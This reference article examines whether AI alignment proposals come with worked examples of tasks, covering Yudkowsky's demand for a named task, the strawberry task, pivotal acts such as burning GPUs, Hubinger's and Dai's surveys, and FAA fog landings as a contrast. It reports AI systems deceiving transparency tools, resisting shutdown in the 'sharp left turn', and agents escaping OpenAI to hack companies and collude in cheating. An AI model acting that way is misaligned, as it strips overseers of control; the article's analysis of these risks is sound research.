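# Do alignment proposals come with worked examples of the tasks they make safe?

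## What a worked example is, and five questions to ask of a proposal

An alignment proposal describes a way to build or train an AI system so that it does what its developers intend. Some proposals are roughly as general as "train the system to be honest". Others include a worked example, which follows a named task from training to use and shows what the method does at each step and what happens when something goes wrong. It might specify which question the system answers, who checks the answer and how, and what happens if the answer turns out to be false.

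Many proposals for advanced AI lack a worked example. They explain how developers would train or check a system, but not what anyone would then ask it to do. Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. The disagreement became well known through a 2022 conversation in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed for a specific task.

### Proposals, and the terms for judging them

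*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A proposal is a whole plan for making a system aligned. A technique is one component of such a plan, such as a transparency tool that lets people inspect a model's internal workings. A piece of theory may contain no plan. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the conjecture that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It bears on how worried to be about advanced AI, but nobody could build a system from it.

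*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) combines techniques into plans. In the simplest plan, developers use reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to train an agent in an environment that favours honesty, cooperation and acceptance of correction. They then search the trained model for signs of deception before releasing it.

The overview judges each plan on its alignment and its competitiveness, and divides each of these into two parts. Outer alignment is about whether developers would like a model that actually pursued the training objective they wrote down. Inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that pursues that objective, or one that pursues something else that happened to earn the same reward. This division is rough. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers the two terms useful for intuition but too imprecise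 to serve as research problems.

Competitiveness is whether a safe system is cheap and capable enough for people to use it in place of an unsafe one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) frames this as limiting the "alignment tax", the extra cost of the safe option, and keeps Hubinger's distinction between the cost of training and the power of the finished system. Tasks matter when judging the system's power. Hubinger asks whether a successful system would satisfy "the use cases for advanced AI", and concedes that, for the simplest plan, the answer depends on which economic niches people want it to fill. The question therefore can't be answered without a list of uses.

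*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for cases where developers could judge a system's behaviour properly but lacked the resources to do so often. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem, in which human judges have limited skill as well as limited time, and may be unable to judge efficiently whether a superhuman system is behaving as they want. Scalable oversight now covers ways of helping people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided.

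A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes that wording from safety engineering and traces the formal start of safety cases to British nuclear power in 1965. The definition requires an engineer to name a use before starting a safety case, but an alignment researcher can write a long and careful proposal without naming one.

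### High stakes and low stakes

Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If a translation tool garbles a few sentences, for example, users complain, the developers retrain it, and little is lost. In a high-stakes task, one or a few bad actions can cause grave or irreversible harm, so retraining comes too late and good average behaviour does little to make up for the damage. The most extreme candidate for such a task in the alignment literature is a pivotal act, a single large task done with an advanced AI to stop others from building a catastrophic one.

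The stakes depend as much on the deployment context as on the model. That context includes who uses the system, for what, with what access and under what checks. Amodei and colleagues distinguish systems that only make recommendations to a person, which have limited room to do harm, from systems that directly run an industrial process. To keep the stakes low, Buhl and colleagues place a hypothetical AI research agent in a datacentre with no outside connection and have its developers reset the datacentre after each run. They argue that these and other limits make the setting a low-stakes one.

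Many low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people cannot understand the steps, things can get steadily worse without any single moment of takeover. A proposal that covers only low-stakes tasks may therefore address a serious danger, though not the sudden and irreversible ones.

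### Three things that people call examples

A paper can contain many examples but no worked example, because "example" can also mean a story of failure or a toy problem.

The best illustration of a story of failure is the fictional office-cleaning robot of Amodei and colleagues. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. It might also knock over a vase because that way is quicker, or try a mopping strategy that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Bostrom's paperclip story, which Burden et al. retell, is a larger-scale example. A superintelligent system told to maximise paperclip production turns the whole Earth into a factory. Ordering it to make one million and then shut down does not help, because it can never be quite certain of its count and so has a reason to keep counting. Such stories do contain a task, and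 the paperclip story has extremely high stakes, but they illustrate why someone needs a method without showing one at work.

A toy problem does have a method, but the task is very small. *Parenting* (2019) describes an agent that moves around a grid watering plants, each of which has a 5 per cent chance of drying out at every time step. If the agent steps into a bucket of water on the grid, it sees the entire garden as green and watered. An agent that scores itself by counting green squares will therefore head for the bucket. An agent that learns from a human "parent", who compares short clips of its behaviour, will avoid the bucket because the parent never prefers a clip in which it steps in the water. The logic is clear, but it relies on a parent who can see the entire garden and recognise the cheat at a glance. People may be unable to check a superhuman system's work in this way, so success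 on the grid is weak evidence that the method would work for such a system.

The office robot could become a worked example if someone specified which office it cleans, how it learned to throw out a sweet wrapper but put aside a phone, how often it asks the staff whether they have lost anything, and what happens when it throws out a phone by mistake. Amodei and colleagues didn't need these details because they were setting out research problems and used the robot only to illustrate them.

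### The five questions

These questions are this reference's own yardstick. The field has no agreed test of this kind.

1. Is there a named task? "Help with medical research" is too wide. "Find out whether this compound damages the liver" would do.
2. Are the stakes high, in the deployment context that the proposal assumes?
3. Are the steps there to follow, from training through to use, for this task in particular?
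4. Is there an answer to failure? Someone or something has to notice the bad action while there is still time to do something about it.
5. Has anyone run any of it, if only on a weaker system or a simpler version of the task?

A stress test means going through the five questions with one specific task in mind, on paper or in practice, to find where a proposal breaks. A proposal often answers some of the questions but not others. In the Bumpers approach, which the AI company Anthropic has described on its Alignment Science Blog, developers repeat training and checking until, as best they can tell, the system is well aligned, or until it fails so consistently that they change plans. After release they keep up substantial monitoring and return to an earlier step if they see serious warning signs. This gives a definite answer to the fourth question. But the second question can't be answered,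 because the release is for "internal R&D and external use", which is much too broad to count as a task.

### A full set of answers: landing in fog

Automatic landing in poor visibility is an ordinary case in which all five questions have answers. The US Federal Aviation Administration authorises airlines to do it, and its *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) describes an acceptable way to get this authorisation.

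The autopilot's narrow task is to land the aircraft in the touchdown zone, a marked-off part of the runway, when the runway visual range (an instrument reading of how far one can see along the runway) is below 1,000 feet. The document gives 300 feet as the lowest range for US operators. The touchdown zone is part of the specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not bring about. A bad landing can kill everyone on board, and nobody can retrain the autopilot and try that landing again.

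The steps begin before the approach. The aircraft's landing system, the crew's qualifications and the classification of the approach each have their own limit. The strictest of the three applies, so a crew authorised for 300 feet needs at least 600 if that is the aircraft's limit. The autopilot should then complete the landing without help. The pilots watch the flight path and the failure warnings, and they must be able to step in, for instance if they judge that the aircraft will miss the touchdown zone.

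The FAA specifies in detail what must happen when equipment fails. With the most capable equipment, the crew uses an "alert height" of 200 feet or less above the runway. If a redundant part of the flight control system fails above that height, the pilots must abandon the landing and climb away, but if it fails below, the aircraft must be able to land safely with what still works. One arrangement uses three autopilots, so that after one fails the other two can still check each other. Simpler equipment cannot finish the landing after such a failure, so the pilots must normally climb away whenever it happens. Several failures together may leave the aircraft unable to land in fog, but they must not prevent it from climbing away safely.

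People have also run it many times. An airline with no experience of such landings and a new type of aircraft first makes 100 of them in ordinary instrument weather, and 90 per cent have to succeed. FAA inspectors should watch at least a tenth of these landings. The airline then typically operates for six months at a visual range no lower than 1,200 feet, and for another six at 700 or 600 feet, before it can go down to 400 or 300 feet.

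A pass mark of 90 per cent is tolerable even for a high-stakes task like this one, because the trial landings take place in weather that lets the pilots see the runway in time to land by hand, so a failure usually does very little harm. In effect, the procedure makes the task low-stakes while the airline is still finding out how well its system works.

The trial landings are also only part of the evidence. A separate FAA document, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems* (2026), has criteria for the equipment, and its appendices include wind models for simulated landings. Feakins and colleagues argue more generally that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes among test aircraft is one step in a longer argument. They criticise much recent work on AI safety cases for looking mainly at the moment of deployment.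 This is a good reason for the third question to start at training.

An autopilot is easier to test than advanced AI in two ways. Anyone can see whether the plane landed in the right place, and the autopilot does not behave better when an inspector is on board. Advanced AI may lack both advantages. A long research answer may be wrong without any reader noticing, and Hubinger doubts that transparency tools would work against a deceptive model actively trying to trick them. A worked example for such a system therefore needs a way to tell whether the task was done correctly, and a reason to expect that good behavior in testing will continue in use.

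### The choice of cases

The following sections cover proposals chosen for their influence on the field and for variety in how they treat tasks. Some have complete mathematics and very small tasks. Others name an enormous task and leave most of the steps to future research, and the company risk reports concern models that people already use. Influential proposals attract follow-up work, which is often where the examples appear, so a count across these cases probably overstates how common worked examples are in the field as a whole.

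## Yudkowsky's demand for a named task, and the replies

Most people know the 2022 conversation from a write-up on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss ideas. In it, Yudkowsky questions junior researchers about their plans. One of them, called Bob, has an idea for inner alignment that assumes somebody has a perfect solution to outer alignment. Developers would then get a human-level oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and have it build a human-level agent. Yudkowsky interrupts to ask what Bob wants the system to do. Bob returns to the mechanics, and Yudkowsky asks again. He compares this to talking to a start-up founder who eagerly describes the product but can't say who the customer is.

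The write-up paraphrases Yudkowsky, who said it missed much of what he had meant. It is good evidence of the question he was asking but weaker evidence of his reasons, which are clearer in his own writing and in the comments below the write-up, where several researchers argued over the demand.

The start-up comparison is only partly apt. A start-up with no customers runs out of money, so its founder finds out fairly soon. Nobody buys an alignment proposal, and one without a use can attract follow-up work for years, so Bob needs the question even more than the founder does. But a founder who names the wrong customer can try another, while Yudkowsky thinks the builders of the first dangerous AI will get a single try, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it. If he is right, Bob needs a correct answer in advance.

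### How an unnamed task can hide a gap

A long reply in the thread, apparently by Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger, mainly argues that when nobody names the task, a proposer can change how capable the system is assumed to be from one objection to the next.

A critic objects that Bob's oracle, a machine that only answers questions, will be useless. Bob answers that a clever enough oracle could design new medicines. The critic then worries that such an oracle could hide something harmful in a design too complicated for anyone to follow. Bob answers that the oracle is only about as clever as a person, and that experts will read everything it writes. Both answers are reasonable, but they are about two different machines. Bob may not have noticed that he has not described one machine that is both clever enough to be useful and easy enough to check.

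This stops working once Bob says that the oracle will design, for example, a drug for a particular liver disease. If experts can check the design, Bob should explain how. If they can't, something else has to keep the patients safe. The argument doesn't depend on how fast AI will progress or how likely a disaster is, so people who reject the rest of Yudkowsky's outlook can still accept it.

A proposer could also close the gap by specifying the system's abilities rather than a task, for instance by covering only systems whose every output an expert can check within an hour. Bob could then no longer switch machines, but nobody could tell whether such a system was useful without naming something to use it for.

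According to the same reply, a plan that exists only in outline will probably turn out too weak to be useful or too strong to be safe, depending on the details. A critic who doesn't know the details has to argue against every version, which is partly why Yudkowsky's 2018 critique of Christiano's amplification proposal was so long.

Another complaint is that a proposer may not have decided what kind of system the proposal is for. Some researchers want a limited AI that does a task and is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Others hope for an AI guided by human values as a whole, for example one that pursues what humanity would want after long reflection. Yudkowsky thinks that both fail. He argues that human values are too complicated to get right on the first try, and that corrigibility conflicts with a reason almost any capable system has to stay switched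 on, which is that it can't fetch coffee or do any other task once it is off. An undecided proposer can dismiss the difficulty with values by thinking of a limited AI, and the difficulty with corrigibility by thinking of a value-guided one. Naming a task usually settles which kind is meant, because an AI that designs one drug, for example, doesn't need to understand everything that people value.

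A plan may also rely on dangerous kinds of reasoning that the task does not require. The reply's example is extensive reasoning about human minds, which could help an AI manipulate people. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an article in a wiki on alignment theory, describes an imaginary AI that is very good at engineering but is not allowed to model human minds in great detail. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, and the AI builds one without simulating whole brains as test cases. Nobody knows whether that is feasible, but the operators could consider leaving out detailed models of people only once they knew what they wanted the AI to build.

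The remaining complaint, that many plans would take too long, depends on Yudkowsky's view that the first developers will have little time before others catch up. The reply concedes that some people reject this view, and suggests that the two sides then argue about the time pressure directly.

The reply cites Yudkowsky's debates with the researcher Richard Ngo in late 2021 as evidence that proposers switch between strong and weak systems. This is one side's description of the other side's habits, so it may show that the pattern occurs, but it is little indication of how common it is.

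### Two strawberries

The best known of the tasks Yudkowsky himself has named appears in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript. The AI has to make two strawberries that are identical "down to the cellular (but not molecular) level" and put them on a plate without destroying the universe. The usual version adds that the AI must then do nothing else.

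Yudkowsky chose strawberries because the AI would have to invent sophisticated biotechnology to copy one, although the task is clearly physically possible. The task also involves no moral puzzle. He thinks that making it safe would still take 90 per cent of the work of alignment, "if not 99%", whereas someone who thinks of alignment mainly as choosing the right values might expect it to be easy.

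The danger is the same as in the paperclip story. The AI can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps trying to make sure. Even without malice, it could build other superintelligences to help, stop people from shutting it down, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries.

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares explains what each part of the task tests in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Copying a strawberry cell by cell tests capability, because a weak system could not do it. If the AI makes strawberries rather than something else, its developers have shown that they can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is either corrigible or very well aligned with a delicate human notion of inaction.

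Soares also describes how developers might wrongly conclude that they have solved all this. A fictional company called OpenMind trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. Then one system becomes far more capable, in areas well beyond its training. Its skills carry over to those areas, but it no longer accepts being removed and tries to avoid shutdown. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn". His main evidence is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented condoms once they were clever enough. A single analogy is weak evidence, since developers can adjust training while it is under way and evolution could not. Soares acknowledges that difference but does not think it saves current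 proposals.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares supplies a method for doing the strawberry task safely. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky says that current methods for getting AI to do anything at all do not seem to him to scale to general intelligence. Soares writes that a solution would have to keep the system aligned through the sharp left turn or align it afterwards, but he doesn't say how. MIRI researchers looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown, and by Yudkowsky's account they failed. The task therefore has a name and high stakes, but it comes without steps, a plan for handling failure or a trial run. This isn't inconsistent of Yudkowsky and Soares, since they present the task as an unsolved problem, but it leaves a junior researcher without an example of a good answer to Yudkowsky's question.

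Critics have objected that "nothing else" can't mean the AI has no other effects, because to make a strawberry it must get atoms from somewhere, run computers that use energy, and perhaps have someone print DNA. The task does not specify which of these effects are acceptable. One defender answers that people could put all the necessary resources in a room, or a football stadium if need be, and that the AI must do the job without steering the world outside. That is a reasonable start, but a proper specification would still have to list which changes outside the stadium count as steering. A commenter on the 2022 write-up tried something similar for an AI that explores other planets, counting it as a violation if the AI dug up more than 10 cubic kilometres of a planet, which is an arbitrary limit but one that can be measured.

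Nobody needs two identical strawberries, either. The critic who objected to "nothing else" would prefer the Wozniak test, in which a simple robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever is there. People can easily verify whether it has affected anything outside the home. The defender replies that the same simplicity makes the test too easy, because the robot can be far less intelligent than the strawberry task requires, and a person can follow everything it does or even steer it by remote control. That reply seems right. Making coffee would be a good first worked example, but it would not test how well a method works on tasks that people cannot follow.

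Another critic suspects that the strawberry task is harder than anything people need from AI. An AI that cared about human life would not want to do nothing once the strawberries were on the plate, because about 1.8 people die every second and it might be able to help them. Training may also produce systems that want more of whatever they have succeeded at, so an AI that has made one strawberry would look for ways to make another. This critic would rather study how to make an AI that cares about dogs, because some humans show that an intelligent being can care about dogs, while there is no known example of one that cares only about a pair of strawberries. If the critic is right, a method could fail the strawberry test and still be good enough for more useful tasks.

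It is also unclear whether the task requires more than humans can understand. One commenter sketched how people might breed genetically identical strawberries, pare down the genome, grow the fruit in darkness and microgravity, and correct the growth of individual cells along the way. The commenter guessed that this would take a thousand people a hundred years. Another participant doubted that it could work, because tiny differences between two growing fruits become large ones. But if people can divide the work into small steps and test each one, an AI could perhaps do it under ordinary supervision, and the task would lose the feature for which Yudkowsky chose it. Nobody in that exchange worked out how to supervise an AI making the strawberries.

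### Burning all the chips

Yudkowsky's other task is a pivotal act. He argued in 2022 that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five other developers would have it too. In his view, a safe AI that does nothing about them only delays the disaster, so somebody has to use an early AI to stop them. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI.

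Yudkowsky doesn't recommend actually sending tiny machines to hunt down chips all over the world, a task he considers needlessly difficult to align. He chose the example because he thinks it would take somewhat more power than a real pivotal act, and because he can truthfully deny advocating it. He thinks all known pivotal acts are too far from respectable opinion to discuss calmly in public.

Yudkowsky asks how a proposal would align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He reports that many proposals describe a system that is either too weak to do this or not easy to align. The example is a useful test even for people who find it appalling. Bob could no longer switch between two oracles, because the task determines how strong the oracle has to be.

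Yudkowsky also claims that there is no "weak" pivotal act, meaning one that a system too weak to be dangerous could carry out and that would still stop other developers. He also thinks people couldn't fully check a plan for a pivotal act before carrying it out, because an AI whose plans people can fully understand is no better at the work than they are. This is too strong as a general claim about checking, since a mathematical proof can be extremely hard to find and easy to check. There is a better argument for his pessimism on Arbital, which describes an oracle that outputs only proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A program checks each proof and discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Such an oracle looks very safe and its answers are easy to check, but nobody has thought of a theorem that would save the world if people knew it was true.

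Arbital defines a pivotal act more broadly than Yudkowsky's argument requires, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Making people much more intelligent could qualify, but curing cancer does not, nor does proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. The definition is deliberately strict because, according to the article, researchers who want a grant may be tempted to write a paper they know they can finish, such as one on robotic cars and unemployed truckers, and then argue through a chain of possibilities that it bears on human survival.

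Arbital's brain-scanning case is the most detailed pivotal act in this literature. The operators use the finished device to upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that one week gives each of them about 190 years to work on alignment. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* prefers a similar idea, running thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers, to melting GPUs. The Arbital case specifies a task, a limit on how the AI may think, and an instruction to keep simulation errors to a minimum. But the article does not explain how the operators would find out that an upload was subtly wrong, and an upload could be slightly mad for more than a century of its own time before the week ended.

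Other researchers think nobody should plan for a pivotal act at all. According to one participant in the 2022 thread, the researcher Andrew Critch believes that no safe pivotal act is available and that pursuing one damages the trust on which cooperation depends. If a company revealed a plan to disable everyone else's chips, its rivals and several governments would have a strong reason to stop it or to get there first. Naming this task would therefore make it harder to carry out, which is not true of most tasks. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes the result from the way of reaching it. On this view, many people's efforts over time might achieve what Yudkowsky wants from a single act.

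### Christiano's broader target

Christiano replied in the thread that he and Yudkowsky often disagree about this, and that Yudkowsky seems to find his view either perplexing or obviously misguided. He expects people to use aligned AI for many different jobs, so he doesn't think a proposal must pick one. He thinks a better target is AI that is competitive and doesn't disempower humanity. He also distrusts detailed stories about the future because they are predictably false. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that people should be suspicious of a story about success if nobody can make it concrete.

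Christiano's target handles the switching problem surprisingly well. By asking for a "competitive" system, he commits himself to one about as capable as the best unsafe system, whatever that turns out to be, so he can't answer a worry about danger by proposing a weaker machine. But this means he has to show that a very strong system is safe for all of its jobs.

His remark about detailed stories applies to forecasts, which become less likely to come true with each added detail, and to plans, which are fragile if they rely on every detail. A worked example does not have to come true. Engineers can simulate a landing in a particular crosswind without predicting that wind. Similarly, Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to burn the GPUs, but the example still exposes weaknesses in proposals. A broad target actually makes examples easier to demand, because if a method is supposed to work for every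 job, its author should be able to work through any job a critic picks. Christiano's own research method relies on concrete cases in much this way, since it involves searching for stories in which a proposal fails.

Much of the thread is about whether competitive aligned AI would be enough. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky's real objection was that nobody can align AI competitively, and thought he should argue for this directly instead of speculating about pivotal acts. Bensinger disagreed. Even if people could build aligned systems as powerful as the strongest misaligned ones, he wrote, they would have to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die, because equal strength does not help when attackers have the advantage. For example, two countries with equally good laboratories are not safe from each other's engineered viruses if making a virus is much easier than making a vaccine.

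Christiano answered that such a problem is a long way off, measured by how much thinking will get done before then. AI systems that represent human interests reasonably well could do a century's worth of thinking in a short calendar time. He estimated that the five years Bensinger had mentioned, following the invention of advanced AI, might contain many thousands of years of thought, and that people living then would have far better help with the problem than anyone has today. He considers the case for a single act weak. He also finds it surprising that MIRI researchers expect a strong world government to come from an AI laboratory taking over the world sooner than from gradual political change or conflict between states. One reader fairly replied that Christiano's own position seemed just as surprising and that he had not argued for it either. Neither gave evidence about the balance between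 attack and defence in any particular technology.

Another reader asked Christiano for a concrete example of future AI helping with alignment, and whether better AI would simply bring dangerous AI sooner. Christiano said that AI could automate his own job, and also the jobs of people who make AI more capable. He added that wanting AI to speed up good developments at the same rate as dangerous ones would be a valid answer. He named a high-stakes occupation, but did not say which problems the AI would work on or how anyone would recognise a correct solution. Both details are needed to know whether the good developments would keep pace.

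One commenter reconstructed Yudkowsky's reasoning for his demand. A single AI might gain overwhelming power very quickly, so somebody has to act before a misaligned one does. A safe design therefore matters only if it can do something on that scale, and its designers need to think about concrete actions from the start. People who expect slower progress can reject the first premise. They expect plenty of early warnings and smaller disasters, and think developers should concentrate on overseeing each generation of systems well. Without the first premise, the case for a *pivotal* task fails. Bob would still have to give his critics some task, because he could still switch between two oracles however slowly AI advanced.

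Yudkowsky may also need an aligned AI to be competitive. If slightly weaker AI systems already do much of the world's work by the time someone builds an aligned one, they will have used up the easy opportunities, and an AI that lags behind them will not be able to do anything pivotal.

### Passwords, plans and basic research

Another commenter in the thread parodied the original dialogue. Alice has an idea for better passwords that uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. Bob, who now plays Yudkowsky's part, tells her to stop describing the mechanics and say what she wants the system to do. Alice says she wants people to be able to prove their identity more securely. Bob asks whether they will use this for good or ill. Alice doesn't know, but thinks the world will probably be better if computers can tell who their users are. The commenter finds her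 attitude perfectly reasonable, and concludes that general work on getting AI to do precisely what people want is likely to help even without an account of how people will use it.

Someone replied that "I hope people will use it for good" is acceptable for authentication but not for alignment, since doing good is the whole point of alignment. That reply is too hasty because, as a second participant pointed out, engineers normally succeed by separating problems. One group could work out how to make an AI pursue any given goal, while others decide which goal to give it. A method for the first job could be valuable even if it didn't address the second.

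The analogy is weak for a different reason, because Alice did name a task. She wants a computer to let in the right person and keep everyone else out. Anyone can say what failure would be (a stranger reads your files) and try to cause it. Alice doesn't specify what the right person does after logging in. So the parody shows that a proposer need not know a system's final purpose, but not that the proposer can do without a task. Bob's oracle still has no task described in as much detail as Alice gives unprompted.

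The history of passwords partly supports both sides. As one reader tells it, early shared computers needed a way to keep users out of each other's files, so they got passwords. Then administrators read the password file and misused it, so engineers began scrambling stored passwords with one-way functions. Attackers worked out how to reverse the scrambling of simple passwords, so sites began to require complicated ones, and later a second proof of identity. Each defence drew on ideas that academics and others had already developed, but engineers used it only when a specific failure made the need clear. That supports doing general research before anyone knows its use. But much of the work also came from watching real systems fail, which is acceptable when a failure exposes some files and much less so when the first failure may leave no chance to try again.

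Several people in the thread distinguished a plan from research meant to improve understanding. One wrote that basic science does not need applications the way a start-up needs customers. Another noted that people donate to MIRI without being able to explain concretely what it will do for alignment. The MIRI side accepted that its past research had been exploratory. Its researchers had no idea how to do alignment and hoped that studying puzzles about reasoning and decision-making would lead to new theory. In its view, Bob was instead proposing a way to design and align an actual system, and someone who does that should know what the system is for. One reader was not sure that Bob was proposing anything, because "Let's suppose we had" sounded more like brainstorming.

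That seems the right thing to disagree about, because the answer decides how much Bob has to provide. One commenter sensibly suggested that someone making a proposal should have a particular use in mind, while someone trying to understand a subject in general should have several, so that the results do not fit only one case. A researcher who studies how models represent facts, for example, does not have to describe a pivotal act, but might ask whether the findings would help to catch a false medical answer, a concealed bug or a forged experimental result. The rule is less helpful for research so early that no use is in sight, which is probably how some of the ideas behind passwords began. Such work does not need an example unless someone offers it as a plan for making AI safe.

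### MIRI's position in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky's question assumed that somebody would soon have an advanced AI and would need a task for it. By 2023 he said that researchers would not solve alignment in a few years, and that he hoped for something like enhancing human intelligence. Arbital lists this as a potential pivotal act, but people, not an AI, would carry it out.

MIRI's more recent statements do not rely on a task for AI either. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Their remedy is a sufficiently aggressive policy response by governments. MIRI also hosts the statement on its own site as *The Problem* (2024), last revised in December 2025. The closest item on Arbital's list to a policy response on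 this scale is a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, which the article counts only as a borderline case of a pivotal act.

After this change, MIRI's own question applies less to MIRI. Someone who wants governments to prevent the building of superintelligence does not have to explain what the superintelligence would do, but does have to explain the policy in comparable detail, including who would inspect the data centres and what would happen if a country refused. Companies that keep building still have to answer Yudkowsky's original question, whether or not his forecast is right.

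In September 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed the year since the publication of the book of the same name. It describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it was worse than the first announcements suggested. These events fit Yudkowsky's warning that a capable system may pursue its task by means nobody wanted. They also give some support to Christiano's emphasis on the wide variety of jobs people give to AI, since the trouble arose without anyone attempting a pivotal act.

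## What surveys of alignment agendas record about tasks

The four surveys of alignment proposals described below, which date from 2019 to 2025, have no entry for the task an AI would do, although some verdicts in Hubinger's 2020 overview depend on assuming one.

### Five stories of success

In 2019 the researcher Wei Dai noticed that people who say they want to build "safe and efficient" AI don't always mean the same thing. Dai suggested asking them for a success story, a scenario in which their research contributes to a good outcome, and described five that were already in circulation:

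- The sovereign singleton is a superhuman AI that takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values.
- The pivotal tool is an oracle or a limited AI that performs one pivotal act and then waits for instructions.
- The corrigible contender has no long-term aims of its own. It acts on its users' short-term preferences and competes with other AI systems for resources and influence.
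- The interim quality-of-life improver belongs to a world whose major powers have agreed to limit AI. Fairly safe, limited systems cure diseases and solve technical problems while researchers work on something better.
- The research assistant helps a leading project extend its lead, either by doing research or by earning money for computing power and staff.

Dai compared the stories on seven dimensions:

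| Story | Autonomy | Difficulty of the safety problems | Reliance on humans being safe | Capability lead needed over other AI | Can trade capability for safety | Needs worldwide coordination | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | High | Very high | Low | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pivotal tool | Low | Medium | High | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrigible contender | Medium | High | High | None | No | No | No |
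| Interim improver | Low | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Some | No | Yes |

None of the table's seven columns is for the task, and such a column would have been hard to fill in. The interim improver and the research assistant have very broad tasks, the pivotal tool's act is not specified, and the contender does whatever its users want. One reader found the list unclear for a similar reason, suspecting that people had different uses in mind for the technologies behind each story. Another asked whether a story should include who deploys the AI and how.

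Dai left out one well-known proposal, Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services, which would replace a single general AI with many systems that each do one kind of work. Dai didn't fill in its row because it was too hard to picture as a success story, and wasn't sure that any safety researcher was aiming for it. The proposal comes closer to naming tasks than most of the five stories do, but Dai was comparing outcomes, and a list of useful jobs does not explain how the world ends up safe.

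One participant doubted that anyone could match research to stories so early, arguing that researchers were "still mostly understanding the rules of the game" and so most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. Someone replied that this was partly true, but that work on safe oracles, for example, mainly serves the pivotal tool story. The first objection is convincing for a tool that shows what a model has learned, since any of the five stories could use one. It is much less convincing for complete plans, which Hubinger's overview compared the following year.

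### Verdicts that change with the task

Hubinger judges all 11 plans by the same four criteria: outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A plan is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train the system without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

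For some other plans, as for the simplest one, the fourth verdict depends on tasks that the survey doesn't list. Imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help, would fall short if important tasks need insights that nobody can break into smaller steps. Another plan trains an agent for one narrow domain, and its usefulness depends on whether anyone needs a more general system. For debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, Hubinger instead bases the verdict on a theorem about which problems arbitrarily strong debaters could settle, and adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong.

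The effect is clearest with two plans that deliberately limit what the AI does.

In the first, called STEM AI, developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it isn't modeling anything else. Without information about people, it should be much worse at deceiving them. For protein folding, Hubinger thinks STEM AI could be a perfectly acceptable substitute for general AI, because such work might cure major illnesses and bring huge economic benefits. STEM AI presumably couldn't be used to run a company, since that would require modeling staff and customers.

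Alignment research is also impossible for STEM AI, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. According to Hubinger, STEM AI is the only one of the 11 plans that can't help with alignment. It might even make matters worse by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build but no easier to align. Hubinger suggests developers could focus on technology that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, but doubts this would work. Whole-brain emulation is close to the task in Arbital's brain-scanning case, so one of the few detailed pivotal acts in the literature might suit a plan that looks useless for alignment research.

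The other plan, microscope AI, gets almost the opposite verdicts. Developers train a model to predict some body of data, check that it isn't also searching for ways to achieve a goal, and then study its internal workings to find out what it has learned. People use this knowledge to make decisions, and the AI itself never acts. Microscope AI can't provide fine motor control, and it doesn't help with large numbers of small decisions if it's too expensive to pay a person to make each one. But Hubinger thinks it has a good chance of providing what people would want from an automated chief executive or AI researcher. Such jobs involve a small number of important decisions, so keeping a human in charge is cheap, and other people may prefer to negotiate with a human.

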